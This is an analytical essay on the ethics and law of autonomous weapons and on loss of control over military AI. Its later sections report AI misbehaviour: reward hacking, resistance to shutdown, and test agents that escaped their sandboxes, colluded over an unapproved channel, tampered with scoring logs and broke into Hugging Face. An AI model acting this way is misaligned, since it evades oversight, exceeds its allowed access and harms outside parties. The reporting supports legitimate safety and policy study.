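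This reply is stronger than Sparrow allows. An officer who releases a weapon knowing he cannot predict what it will attack has made a reckless choice, and we can blame him for it even though he did not pick the victims. If the weapon passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could have expected, the deaths look more like an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

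Lawyers have the narrower worry that commanders could escape criminal liability. Under the usual rule, a commander is guilty of a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known about it and failed to act, and he may not understand the software well enough to meet that test. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong, and suggests adapting those doctrines. Heyns's report also mentions assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing recordings of every lethal use. Such rules could probably close most of the gap in responsibility for weapons that only match objects to a profile.

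Sparrow notes that a version of the responsibility gap also arises without autonomous weapons, when a pilot fires because an AI system has misidentified a target. Adding human approval may therefore still leave it unclear who is to blame, especially if the review is only nominal.

### Dignity

The dignity argument is that killing a person by a machine's calculation wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed them. Heyns believed that a human must decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each life lost. Machines cannot do this because, as he told the Human Rights Council, they "lack morality and mortality" (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). Human Rights Watch adds that an algorithm reduces its targets to data points and cannot understand what a life is worth.

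Heyns wrote that it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average, and that if it is wrong, nothing could justify their use. Someone who accepts this argument must be willing to let more people die so that human beings make the decisions.

*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) describes both critics and supporters of the argument. An obvious objection is that killing with older weapons is no more respectful. A bomb does not understand the value of life, and a bomber crew may never see the people it kills. A landmine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity permits these weapons, it is hard to see why it should forbid a drone that at least checks whether someone is a soldier.

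Mines are a poor counterexample to the dignity argument, because many people condemn them for the same reason. Sparrow says that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Bombs are a better counterexample. A defender can reply that someone decided to bomb that particular building and had to think about who was inside. But this reply locates the wrong in how the attacker decides rather than in how the victim dies. It also implies that a careless bombing may show less respect than a carefully planned use of an autonomous weapon.

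The dignity argument is more convincing where a machine would replace a soldier or police officer who can see the other person. A soldier may hold fire out of pity even when the law would let him shoot, and the target loses that chance if a machine takes his place. If the machine replaced an artillery barrage, the target would not have had that chance anyway. Police normally have to justify using force against a particular individual. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he called the use of unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity".

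### Whether the law requires a human decision

Asaro makes a related argument about law. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He argues that courts need human judges because justice consists partly in a person weighing the evidence and listening to competing interpretations, so a program would not be an acceptable substitute however accurate it was. He thinks the law of war likewise imposes a duty to deliberate about human lives, which nobody may delegate to a machine.

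Asaro wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. The ICRC agrees with Asaro that the law places duties on people. One treaty, for example, places them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the ICRC draws a milder conclusion, because it regards the person who activates an autonomous weapon as having decided to attack. If that person can properly judge all the possible strikes beforehand, the attack may comply with the law.

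His version is harder to defend as an account of existing law, because officers who order artillery fire on an enemy position do not consider each soldier in it and are not legally required to. It is more persuasive as a proposal for a new law, though states would have to agree on how specific the decision must be, which is part of the dispute over meaningful human control.

### Arguments from scale

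Autonomous weapons might also let fewer people carry out mass killings. If every armed drone needs a pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. A handful of people could launch the same number of autonomous drones. Heyns feared that governments could use such weapons to suppress protests, and repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Unlike bombs, which governments can already use to kill thousands of people, drones that recognise individuals could kill members of one group and leave everyone around them unharmed.

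Heyns and Asaro expected autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups, which are less likely than states to obey any rules. This is a reason to act early, but it also casts doubt on whether a treaty would work. Heyns observed that civilian and military robots share much of their technology, so an armed group might build a crude weapon from commercial parts even if states had signed a treaty. A ban could still keep the best military versions out of arms markets and stockpiles.

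The third fear is that governments would go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers. Heyns thought this could raise the total number of deaths even if each war killed fewer people. Nobody knows the real figures, but if, for example, each war caused 30% fewer deaths and wars became 50% more frequent, total deaths would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Heyns added that enemies who find no soldiers to fight may attack civilians instead.

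Drones and high-altitude bombing already reduce the risk to the side that uses them, and few people would oppose body armour because it makes war safer for soldiers. Heyns answers that reducing a soldier's risk is different from removing it, which he calls one-sided killing. The difference is real, but remotely piloted drones already remove most of the physical risk. Autonomy therefore adds less to this concern than to the danger of mass killing, which depends on how many people are needed to carry it out.

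### The Red Cross position and the US reply

The ICRC does not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended that states adopt new binding rules with three parts:

1. Prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons that people design or use to apply force against persons.
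3. Restrict all others, through a combination of limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and timely intervention.

The ICRC's 2026 paper makes the restrictions more specific. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. If supervision is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself. Phalanx, a naval gun that automatically fires at incoming anti-ship missiles, could probably remain in service under these rules, but a sentry gun that shot intruders by itself could not. The proposal does not cover decision-support systems, which the ICRC treats separately.

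The United States has long held that existing law is enough. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, and states can check new weapons against it before using them. On this view, a ban could also do harm by stopping armies from developing weapons that would spare civilians.

The ICRC accepts part of the US case, saying that rigorous legal reviews should already lead states to adopt many of the limits it proposes. But it argues that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would settle this disagreement. It also thinks existing law does not resolve all the ethical questions.

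The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and 1996, but most decided that this was not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. An American official could fairly object to the comparison, because better sensors might distinguish soldiers from children, which mines cannot do. The ICRC favours acting early, arguing that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before anyone had used the weapons in battle. It and the UN secretary-general have urged states to finish negotiations by 2026. A review conference is due that year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons by consensus.

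### A weapon that never misidentified a target

Suppose an autonomous weapon never mistook a civilian for a combatant and recognised every surrender. It might still fire at a tank beside a clinic, or attack someone it had correctly identified as protected. Suppose a second version also respected distinction and proportionality in every attack. The table shows which arguments against autonomous weapons would still apply to each version.

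| Argument | The weapon never misidentifies a target | Its attacks also always respect distinction and proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot foresee whom it will strike | Mostly answered | Answered |
| Machines cannot judge distinction | Answered | Answered |
| Machines cannot judge proportionality | Survives | Answered |
| Responsibility gap | Survives | Answered |
| Dignity | Survives | Survives |
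| The law requires a human decision | Survives | Survives |
| Cheap mass killing | Survives | Survives if others can remove the safeguards |
| Spread to armed groups | Survives | Survives if others can remove the safeguards |
| Lower threshold for war | Survives | Survives |

The responsibility gap remains under the first version, because the aircraft in Sparrow's example correctly identified the people it bombed. Under the second version, there would be no war crimes of this kind to answer for. Sparrow also wants someone to answer for the lawful killing of enemy soldiers, but the commander could fairly do that, because he ordered a lawful attack and it went as he intended.

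The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on the risk of unlawful strikes. If the weapons could reliably avoid such strikes, the ban would lose much of its legal support, though the ethical argument from human dignity would remain. A government that rejected that argument would have little reason to accept this ban, unless it feared what others might do with similar weapons.

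That fear could grow as the weapons improved. Accurate identification protects civilians only if the user wants to spare them, and a militia could use the same ability to find members of an ethnic group. A weapon that reliably spared civilians would also remove one of the main political objections to starting a war. Testing the weapon could not settle how much these dangers matter, because that depends on predictions about how governments and armed groups would act.

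## Loss of control

The loss-of-control objection is about systems that escape human control. The dangers of a flawless autonomous weapon, by contrast, come from people who fully control it. The loss-of-control objection rests more on theory than the other two, but since July 2026 its supporters have also been able to cite a well-documented incident.

### What counts as losing control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared current definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and whether people could recover. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, counts an event as loss of control only if there is "no clear path to regaining control", but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not set this condition. Armed forces also use the phrase for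 other things, such as an enemy taking over a weapon. An admiral and an AI researcher could therefore agree that loss of control is a serious danger while thinking of different events.

Stix and her co-authors suggest three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it may require a lot of resources. Strict loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. A drone that stopped following orders for an hour and then ran out of fuel would probably be a deviation, while a cyberweapon that kept a country's power stations offline for weeks would be closer to bounded loss of control.

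*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines loss of control as a "hypothetical state" in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. This definition usefully separates disobedience from loss of control. If a system breaks a rule but someone can switch it off and repair the damage, its operator still has control.

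### The argument step by step

The argument begins with training, when developers reward outputs they like and the model changes in whatever way earns more reward. Developers do not write the model's aims into it line by line. An "aim" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps working towards, whether or not the system is conscious.

When the reward measures the wrong thing, training can produce an aim that nobody intended. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

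An AI agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent learns to protect a convoy in exercises where every unknown vehicle is hostile. It may have learned to stop hostile vehicles or to stop all unknown ones, and nobody could tell which from the exercises. The difference would matter on a real road, where some unknown vehicles are not hostile.

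The next step in the argument is that a capable system may resist correction, because it will usually achieve less of almost any aim if someone shuts it down or retrains it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for nearly every final goal. A system may therefore try to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to survive, as long as it has an aim that a shutdown would interrupt and understands that it would.

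The claim has some mathematical support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Turner and colleagues about agents that learn from rewards. For most possible rewards, the best policy keeps a wide range of options open, and a system that is off has none. But the proof concerns agents that act optimally, and real models do not. A chess program plays to win but does not try to stay switched on, because the off switch is not part of its game. The worry applies to systems that can plan actions in the real world, which includes the off switch.

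Finally, oversight may weaken as systems improve. A person cannot check thousands of actions a minute, and a more capable system may also be better at hiding what it does. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a model that understands how training works might give its trainers the answers they want until they deploy it, so they could learn little from its good behaviour beforehand. Operators might also hand over more decisions because the system usually does well, until nobody can follow what it is doing.

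Operators could still control a system with unintended aims if they limited what it could do and monitored it closely. Software can do some of the monitoring, so it need not be slower than the system. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether these measures would be enough for highly capable systems.

The argument holds only if all three steps are true. If each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that such chains show a catastrophe is conceivable but give governments little to act on, so they may as well wait for clearer signs. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors reply, in effect, that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome would justify treating it as a security priority. Nobody has a good method for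 estimating these probabilities, so the argument is more useful as a reason to look for evidence than as a forecast.

### What war might add

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers could make loss of control more likely. Its answers are hypotheses, which it describes as the most speculative part of its analysis and does not quantify. They also assume that the warring parties can obtain highly capable AI.

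One hypothesis is that rivalry leads armed forces to deploy systems too early. Making a system safer may take time or reduce its performance, and a government that is losing a war may not want to wait. But war could also make commanders more cautious, because an unpredictable weapon might lose them a battle. Commanders did take a precaution after Patriot shot down the British Tornado, though it did not prevent the next accident. The hypothesis depends largely on whether safety reduces performance, which the paper treats as an open question.

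War might also lead people to give AI systems more access. A model that can only answer questions can mislead an officer, but if it were connected to a command network, it could issue orders itself. According to the paper, this danger is greatest in a fragile state that has been at war for years and uses AI to replace officials it no longer has. If the state instead used AI to help its remaining officials keep records and supervise one another, human control might improve.

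Mistakes would probably be harder to discover in a war. Outsiders may lack reliable information from the fighting, may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused what they see, and may have no safe way to reach the system and stop it. Satellite images and public data could help with the lack of information, but they would help much less if the software runs on a classified network. The armed force using it may also have reasons not to admit that anything went wrong.

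Several systems could also fail together even if none is misaligned. For example, one side's software might treat the other side's automatic alert as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert, which the other side's software then treats as confirmation. Someone watching only one system might see nothing wrong. This is the most convincing of the paper's hypotheses, because it doesn't require any system to have unintended aims. However, the paper leaves open whether such wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI creates.

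### Weapons built to survive

The paper on military cyber agents warns of a more specific danger, which is losing control of software that can copy itself. It criticizes military ethicists as well as AI safety researchers, because the ethicists concentrate on physical weapons, where losing control would usually do limited harm. The paper compares a rogue drone to an industrial accident because a drone, unlike software, still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance.

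The main concern in the paper is therefore AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. It predicts that states will aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a government leverage over its enemies. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders or cuts them off. Rivalry would encourage states to field such agents before fully testing them.

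An armed force would want its cyberweapon to survive the enemy's attempts to remove it. The paper describes an agent spread over many computers in different countries, so that seizing any one would not stop it. This design would also make the weapon hard for its owner to stop. An agent meant to retaliate when orders stop arriving would have to distinguish a destroyed government from a broken connection, and a mistake could start a war.

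Here the designers would have built in the resistance to correction themselves. This makes the case for concern stronger, because it does not depend on disputed claims about what training produces. But the danger is also easier to avoid, since a state can decide not to build a weapon this way, or can make it expire after a set time, much as the ICRC proposes for unsupervised autonomous weapons.

The paper considers whether such agents would be too fragile to do much damage, since language models make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and defenders could deliberately deceive them. It argues that computer networks are more orderly than battlefields, and that two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without being able to adapt. These attacks show that a cyberweapon can get out of control without being intelligent. They are weaker evidence that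 an intelligent one would be worse, because the extra complexity also gives it more ways to fail.

Another objection is that a large AI model would be too conspicuous to hide. The paper notes that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone noticed. But stealing data once is easier than running a large model on other people's computers for months, and the paper acknowledges that slow connections would hamper an agent spread across many machines. In 2025 it found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Of the abilities such an agent would need, it considered deciding what to do inside an unfamiliar network the weakest. Events in 2026 have made that weakness less reassuring.

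### What the experiments have found

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers separately scored how well each study measured the property it claimed to measure, how much of that property it covered, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

| Property | Verdict | Main weakness of the evidence |
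|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | Weakly plausible | Tests mostly used programming and other technical tasks |
| Copying itself to other computers | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | One study, whose results may reflect inconsistent behaviour |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Results come from narrow, controlled settings |
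| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Low rates, or artificial training and prompts |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Contrived crises made the threat obvious |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible | Knowledge of itself is hard to separate from memorised text |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Most studies steered models strongly towards deceiving |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. It is not a probability. The self-preservation results show why the reviewers were cautious. One study put 16 models in invented emergencies in which a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. Some models acted harmfully, but they may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve rather than trying to stay in operation. In another study, such behaviour became much less common when the researchers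 removed information that the model's values were about to change.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. A few models then rewrote the program that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

The review does not find that loss of control is unlikely. It covers models released up to mid-2025, which more capable ones have since replaced, and it does not estimate how the eight properties would combine. It leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over too many decisions. It also does not find that models can do in a war what they do in a programming test, and the studies of agency include this gap among their limitations. The reviewers chose influential studies, which tend to report striking results,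 so a preference for sceptical papers probably does not explain their modest verdict.

They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically without causing harm. This is a fair point, but supporters of the objection could use it to explain away almost any lack of strong evidence. The review's negative verdict on situational awareness still shows that experiments can count against the theory, though that verdict is also the one most sensitive to how strictly the reviewers score the studies. Models that recognise tests complicate all of this work.

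### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had not intended to release. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists the intrusion among recent loss-of-control incidents, along with another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

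OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) communicated through an unapproved channel. Within four hours they found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with its logs.

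The agents were trying to get a better score. In the test, ExploitGym, they had to use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer by cheating, but kept going because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the later attacks could not have improved their results.

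OpenAI has published parts of the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model generates while working on a task. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Another wrote that its instructions did not cover real outside systems and paused. It continued after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop others from moving private data.

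Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests, but it did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

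Judging by public accounts, the intrusion looks like what Stix and her co-authors call a deviation. The agents obtained some private data and wide access to another company's systems, but people could stop them once the intrusion was noticed. It is harder to place on the warning scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. The lowest level of concern on that scale is for behaviour that appears only in research, and measurable harm is a sign of the second-highest level. The intrusion began in a research test but did harm outside it.

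### Two readings of the intrusion

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says its agents took dangerous actions no human had directed. According to CyberScoop, a computer security news site, the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks the incident might be the last such warning.

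Much of the evidence fits the theoretical argument. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. During the intrusion, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. If Bostrom's argument is right, we should expect this from systems with almost any goal. There is less evidence that the agents resisted correction. They restored their means of communication after OpenAI had cleared it in a repair, but OpenAI does not report that they resisted when it stopped the tests.

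Khlaaf rejects the suggestion that AI models carried out recent cyberattacks of their own will. She said on Democracy Now! that companies had built models to carry out cyberattacks, told them to do so and run them in an insecure environment. She was speaking of recent cases in general and did not mention Hugging Face by name, but her description fits that case. In her view, talk of autonomy shifts blame from the companies to their products, and in war it would allow an army to say that the AI had made the decision.

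More generally, Khlaaf, who worked on safety in the nuclear and aviation industries before she joined OpenAI, says that AI companies have borrowed safety engineers' terms and changed their meaning. Safety engineers ask whether a system is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose, so that its output does not get anyone hurt, while the companies ask whether it is autonomous, has intentions or is conscious. Even a model that passed every test for hidden aims could still translate "payment" as "payload".

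OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have and without its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so it can hardly blame the models for the breach.

But Khlaaf's claim that AI "only does what we tell it to do" is too strong. OpenAI told the agents to attack test programs, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. She acknowledges that people often specify tasks imprecisely, which explains part of what happened. It explains less well why an agent continued after writing that the target was probably outside its task.

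Both sides sometimes overstate the importance of intent, since loss of control does not require malice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI denied the models had acted with malice, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A company can be fully responsible for a system whose aims it failed to foresee, and a safety engineer would also count the intrusion as a failure because the system did not perform as intended. Khlaaf's warning about blame is therefore sound even if the agents were misaligned, but it is not evidence that they were aligned.

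An AI system can also act autonomously without its operators losing control of it. In the same programme, the presenter described an AI-assisted attack on a government target in Taiwan, which people suspected had come from China. The AI reportedly revised its own plans throughout the attack. If it was doing what the attackers wanted, they had not lost control of it, however little they supervised it.

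### Telling error, bad specification and misalignment apart

An AI system could attack the wrong network for several reasons, each requiring a different fix. It may have been mistaken about which network it was in. Its developers may have specified its task or rewards badly. Or it may have pursued an aim its operators did not share, even though it had good information about what they wanted.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence from the Hugging Face case |
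|---|---|---|
| Error | The system mistook an outside computer for part of its task, and stops when it has the right information | Weak, because some agents wrote that Hugging Face lay outside the task |
| Bad specification | The instructions allowed the behaviour or training rewarded it, and clear limits put an end to it | Fairly strong, because training had rewarded similar cheating |
| Misalignment | The behaviour continues under clear limits, especially if the system tries to conceal it | Suggestive, because some agents overrode their own doubts and tried to alter logs |

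Bad specification can cause misalignment. If developers mistakenly reward cheating during training, the model may later cheat despite clear instructions not to. This seems the most likely explanation for the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, Khlaaf is right about who caused the problem, and OpenAI is right to call the result misalignment.

The best test would be to rerun the same tasks and change one thing at a time, for instance by forbidding the agents to touch outside systems. OpenAI has done something close to this. When it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software of its public chatbot, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Because OpenAI changed both at once, the result does not show how much clearer instructions alone would have achieved.

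According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish whether agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's repairs address the cause. This could take weeks or months. A model's written reasoning would be useful but not conclusive evidence, because models have concealed their reasoning in research cited by Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors.

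Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face case, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour had first appeared in May, during training, so the public account of its origins depends mainly on OpenAI's own analysis.

A military investigation would probably face greater difficulties. The public still does not know whether Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target, and that is a much simpler question than what goal a model was pursuing. To find out why an AI agent had attacked the wrong network, investigators would need its logs, the instructions it had received and a copy of the model to test. If the agent was a secret weapon, or the enemy had destroyed the computers it ran on, the investigators might have none of these.

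## Whether a human approver makes a real difference

A person who has to approve each attack can stop one on the wrong target, whether the software made an error, had a badly specified task or pursued an aim of its own. The three objections differ on how much this helps. The autonomy objection depends on approval making a difference, since its supporters ask for human judgement before a machine attacks anyone. Khlaaf thinks approval makes little difference, because she doubts that the person will refuse. For those who fear losing control, approval helps only if the system cannot act without it and the approver can tell what the system is doing.

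### Direct and indirect harm

Blanchard and Bruun think the distinction matters because an autonomous weapon's mistake can kill directly, while a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. The safeguards therefore differ. Most safeguards for an autonomous weapon have to be in place before launch: limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, and tests that certify the weapon for its task. After launch, a supervisor may still be able to switch it off. For decision support, the main question is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output, since a kill switch would not help an officer who believes a false report.

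The legal concerns also differ. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge its attacks before launch, whereas an officer using decision support judges each target with the system's output available and may rely on it too heavily. The duty to review new weapons for legality clearly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun note that it is less clear how far it covers software that only advises.

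Suppose software picks 1,000 targets and 50 are false. An autonomous weapon would attack all 50. If an officer reviews the list and refuses 80% of the false targets, 10 remain. If he refuses only 4% of them, 48 remain, and his review has made almost no difference. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the share of false recommendations that people refuse, which is unknown.

Even an officer who approves every name may make some difference. At the 20 seconds per name that sources reported for Lavender, one officer can approve at most 180 names an hour, so a larger campaign needs more officers. Those officers can also tell others what happened. The public knows about Lavender's reported review times only because people who took part described them to a journalist.

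### Approval under pressure

Khlaaf accepts that the two kinds of system differ on paper. She told Democracy Now! that people use the distinction to argue that an AI system is safe even if it makes mistakes, because a human will correct them. In practice, she said, people under the time pressure of war approve its recommendations without looking for other evidence. She added that AI systems "are often used to launder accountability".

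The same programme played a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command. He promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. These claims are compatible if the software speeds up information gathering without reducing the time officers have to decide, but they conflict if officers have to keep up with a faster flow of targets.

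*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes time pressure caused by the situation from time pressure created by commanders. An air-defence crew has to hurry because a missile is approaching, but an analyst with a list of suspects could often take longer. In Gaza, according to Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine*, automation raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and officers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

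Blame may also push officers towards approval. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while one who approves a bad target can blame the software. This would affect even an alert officer with no automation bias. Officers also face mental pressure to approve, because the software's suggestion is in plain view while reasons to doubt it take effort to find, and because later judgements tend to stay close to the first answer a person sees.

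Blanchard and Bruun concede much of this. They write that an operator who passively approves recommendations has turned decision support into a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They think the risk depends partly on who may authorise a strike and on how closely the software is connected to a weapon. In some experimental systems, for instance, the software automatically aims the weapon for its user. They therefore disagree with Khlaaf less than it first appears, since they accept that the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons can disappear, though she holds that in war it usually does.

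### Two experiments on trust in machines

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. Each participant did five practice rounds and ten real ones.

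People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it better. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often with AI advice, in more than 25% of rounds, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

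These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were members of the public, and only 25 of them answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results at the top of the scale may be weak evidence about real experts.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

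| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted estimate accounts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill does not explain the gap. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. This is good evidence against the claim that people accept any advice from a machine.

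The last row suggests that people also trust machines too little, but its figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But the 702 people in the public sample each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser 45% of the time, which makes about 1,580 rounds with an adviser. The percentages are based on almost the same number, 1,592. The last row's figure therefore seems to include rounds in which a person was right from the start and the AI agreed. Real distrust of good advice is likely to be less common, though the published figures do not show by how much.

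Too little trust can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An officer who wrongly ignores a recommendation to attack may miss a military target, but one who wrongly ignores a warning that a target is civilian may kill civilians. Training officers to doubt every output would therefore be a poor remedy.

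The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, because officers should trust a system more if it has passed thorough tests. But the well-tested adviser in the experiment was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were relying on what they had been told about its testing. If companies test their own products badly, as Khlaaf fears, officers could be misled in the same way into trusting an unreliable system.

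The study has other limits. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did. Nobody assigned people to military training at random, so the training may not explain the result. The experiment also could not detect failures to act when the machine gave no warning.

The experiment's most important limit for targeting is that participants answered before they saw the advice and had a picture to check it against. An analyst reviewing a list from Maven or Lavender starts with the machine's answer and may have no separate evidence. Also, nobody in the experiment pressed the cadets to approve more targets. So Khlaaf's claim about approval under the pressures of war may still be right, though she has not shown how often it is.

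Kahn and colleagues question the best-known report of hurried approval. In a footnote citing *The Washington Post*, they write that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide on Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more careful officers might have changed little, because they would still have applied their commanders' threshold.

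### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases of misplaced trust come from air defence. Three airmen died in 2003 when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Between the two accidents, another battery locked on to an American F-16.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so threatens the battery. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A short wait might have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it, but a crew facing a real missile could not have waited long.

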